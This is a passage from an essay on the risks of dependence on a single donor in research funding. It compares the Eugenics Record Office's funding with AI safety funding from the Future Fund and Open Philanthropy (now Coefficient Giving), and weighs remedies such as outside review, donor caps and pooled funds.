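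A better test would compare how often grantees and other researchers in the same field criticise a funder's favourite ideas. Funders could help by publishing lists of the applicants they turned down, with the applicants' consent. Without such a comparison, both the claims that donors silence critics and the donors' denials rest on anecdotes.

### Spreading the risk

Outside review has the best record of the available remedies because it helped close the Eugenics Record Office. But the Carnegie Institution chose when to bring in reviewers and whether to follow their advice. A review would work better if the donor agreed in advance to publish the report and respond by a fixed date.

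An endowment protects a field against a sudden loss of income, but it can protect bad work just as well. The Eugenics Record Office cost a little over $1 million in about 29 years, or about $35,000 a year. If Harriman's $500,000 earned 5% a year, it brought in $25,000, most of what the office needed. According to DNALC's notes, which raise the point in the office's defence, the office cost the Carnegie Institution very little after subtracting the endowment income. A fixed-term endowment, reviewed before renewal, would keep some of the security without protecting a failed programme indefinitely.

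Having several donors helps only if they are independent. The Future Fund gave more than 100 people their own grantmaking budgets, and by mid-June 2022 they had made 168 grants worth about $31 million. More people were choosing projects, but all the money came from one source and stopped on the same day. Having several donors can also keep a bad idea going. When the foundations behind the Eugenics Record Office began to lose faith in it, Laughlin and some wealthy supporters founded the Pioneer Fund to pay for eugenic research, with Laughlin as its first president.

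A simpler protection is a limit on how much any one donor may give. GiveWell accepts no more than 20% of its operating expenses from Open Philanthropy's successor and its main backer, Good Ventures. If every donor to an organisation stayed below 20%, its effective number of donors would be at least five, because

sum of squared shares ≤ 0.20 × sum of shares = 0.20.

GiveWell can afford to turn money away because many people give to it. Few young research groups could do the same.

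Government funding can replace a departing donor, and governments now supply a large part of the known grants for AI safety research. But a field can also become dependent on government funding, as the recent threats to American climate laboratories show. A mix of private and public funders is probably safer than either alone, since a donor's bankruptcy and a change of government seldom happen at the same time.

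In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving and turned its programmes into funds that other donors can join (Coefficient Giving 2025). Until then most of its money had come from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Good Ventures, and it had helped them give away more than $4 billion. In 2024 it directed over $100 million from other donors, and by November 2025 it had directed more than twice as much that year. An earlier fund to reduce lead poisoning had raised $125 million from twelve partners.

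The new funds could make a sudden stop less damaging, because if one donor left, the others' money would remain. They do much less to reduce steering or self-censorship. If twelve donors pay into a fund and the same staff choose the grants, a researcher whose proposal those staff dislike is no better off. Coefficient Giving also offers donors lists of possible grants to choose from, which spreads the decisions a little more, but its staff still write the lists. Coefficient Giving gave early support to Longview Philanthropy, one of the main funders of AI welfare research, so even these two organisations are not wholly separate. A year after the change, nobody has published evidence on whether it has made any field less dependent.

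### The case for one patient donor

Coefficient Giving's account of its own history contains the best defence of concentrated funding. It began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and says it "jumpstarted" the field. This somewhat overstates its role, since other donors had already paid for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Puerto Rico conference. But few others were willing to spend as much for as long on a subject that most computer scientists thought strange.

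A neglected subject nearly always gets almost all its early money from one donor, because a subject with several willing donors would not be neglected. Sol Price, for example, paid for Leroy Hood's DNA sequencer without waiting for other funders to agree. Relying on one donor at the start is therefore often a sign of neglect, and is a concern only if it lasts for decades.

Like Price, Harriman was a patient donor who needed nobody's agreement. But Price would soon know whether Hood's machine could read DNA, while the Eugenics Record Office could go on collecting family histories whether or not they meant anything. Coefficient Giving itself names poor feedback as a weakness of philanthropy, since a failing charity does not run out of money as a failing company does. A lone donor to a field without quick tests could make up for this by funding the field's critics as well as its supporters.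 A few sceptics cost much less than a research centre.

Tuna and Moskovitz plan to give away most of their wealth in their lifetimes, so the fields that depend on them will eventually need other funders. For bioethics, those funders were medical schools and hospitals. The most likely funders of AI welfare research are currently AI companies, which have a stake in the findings.
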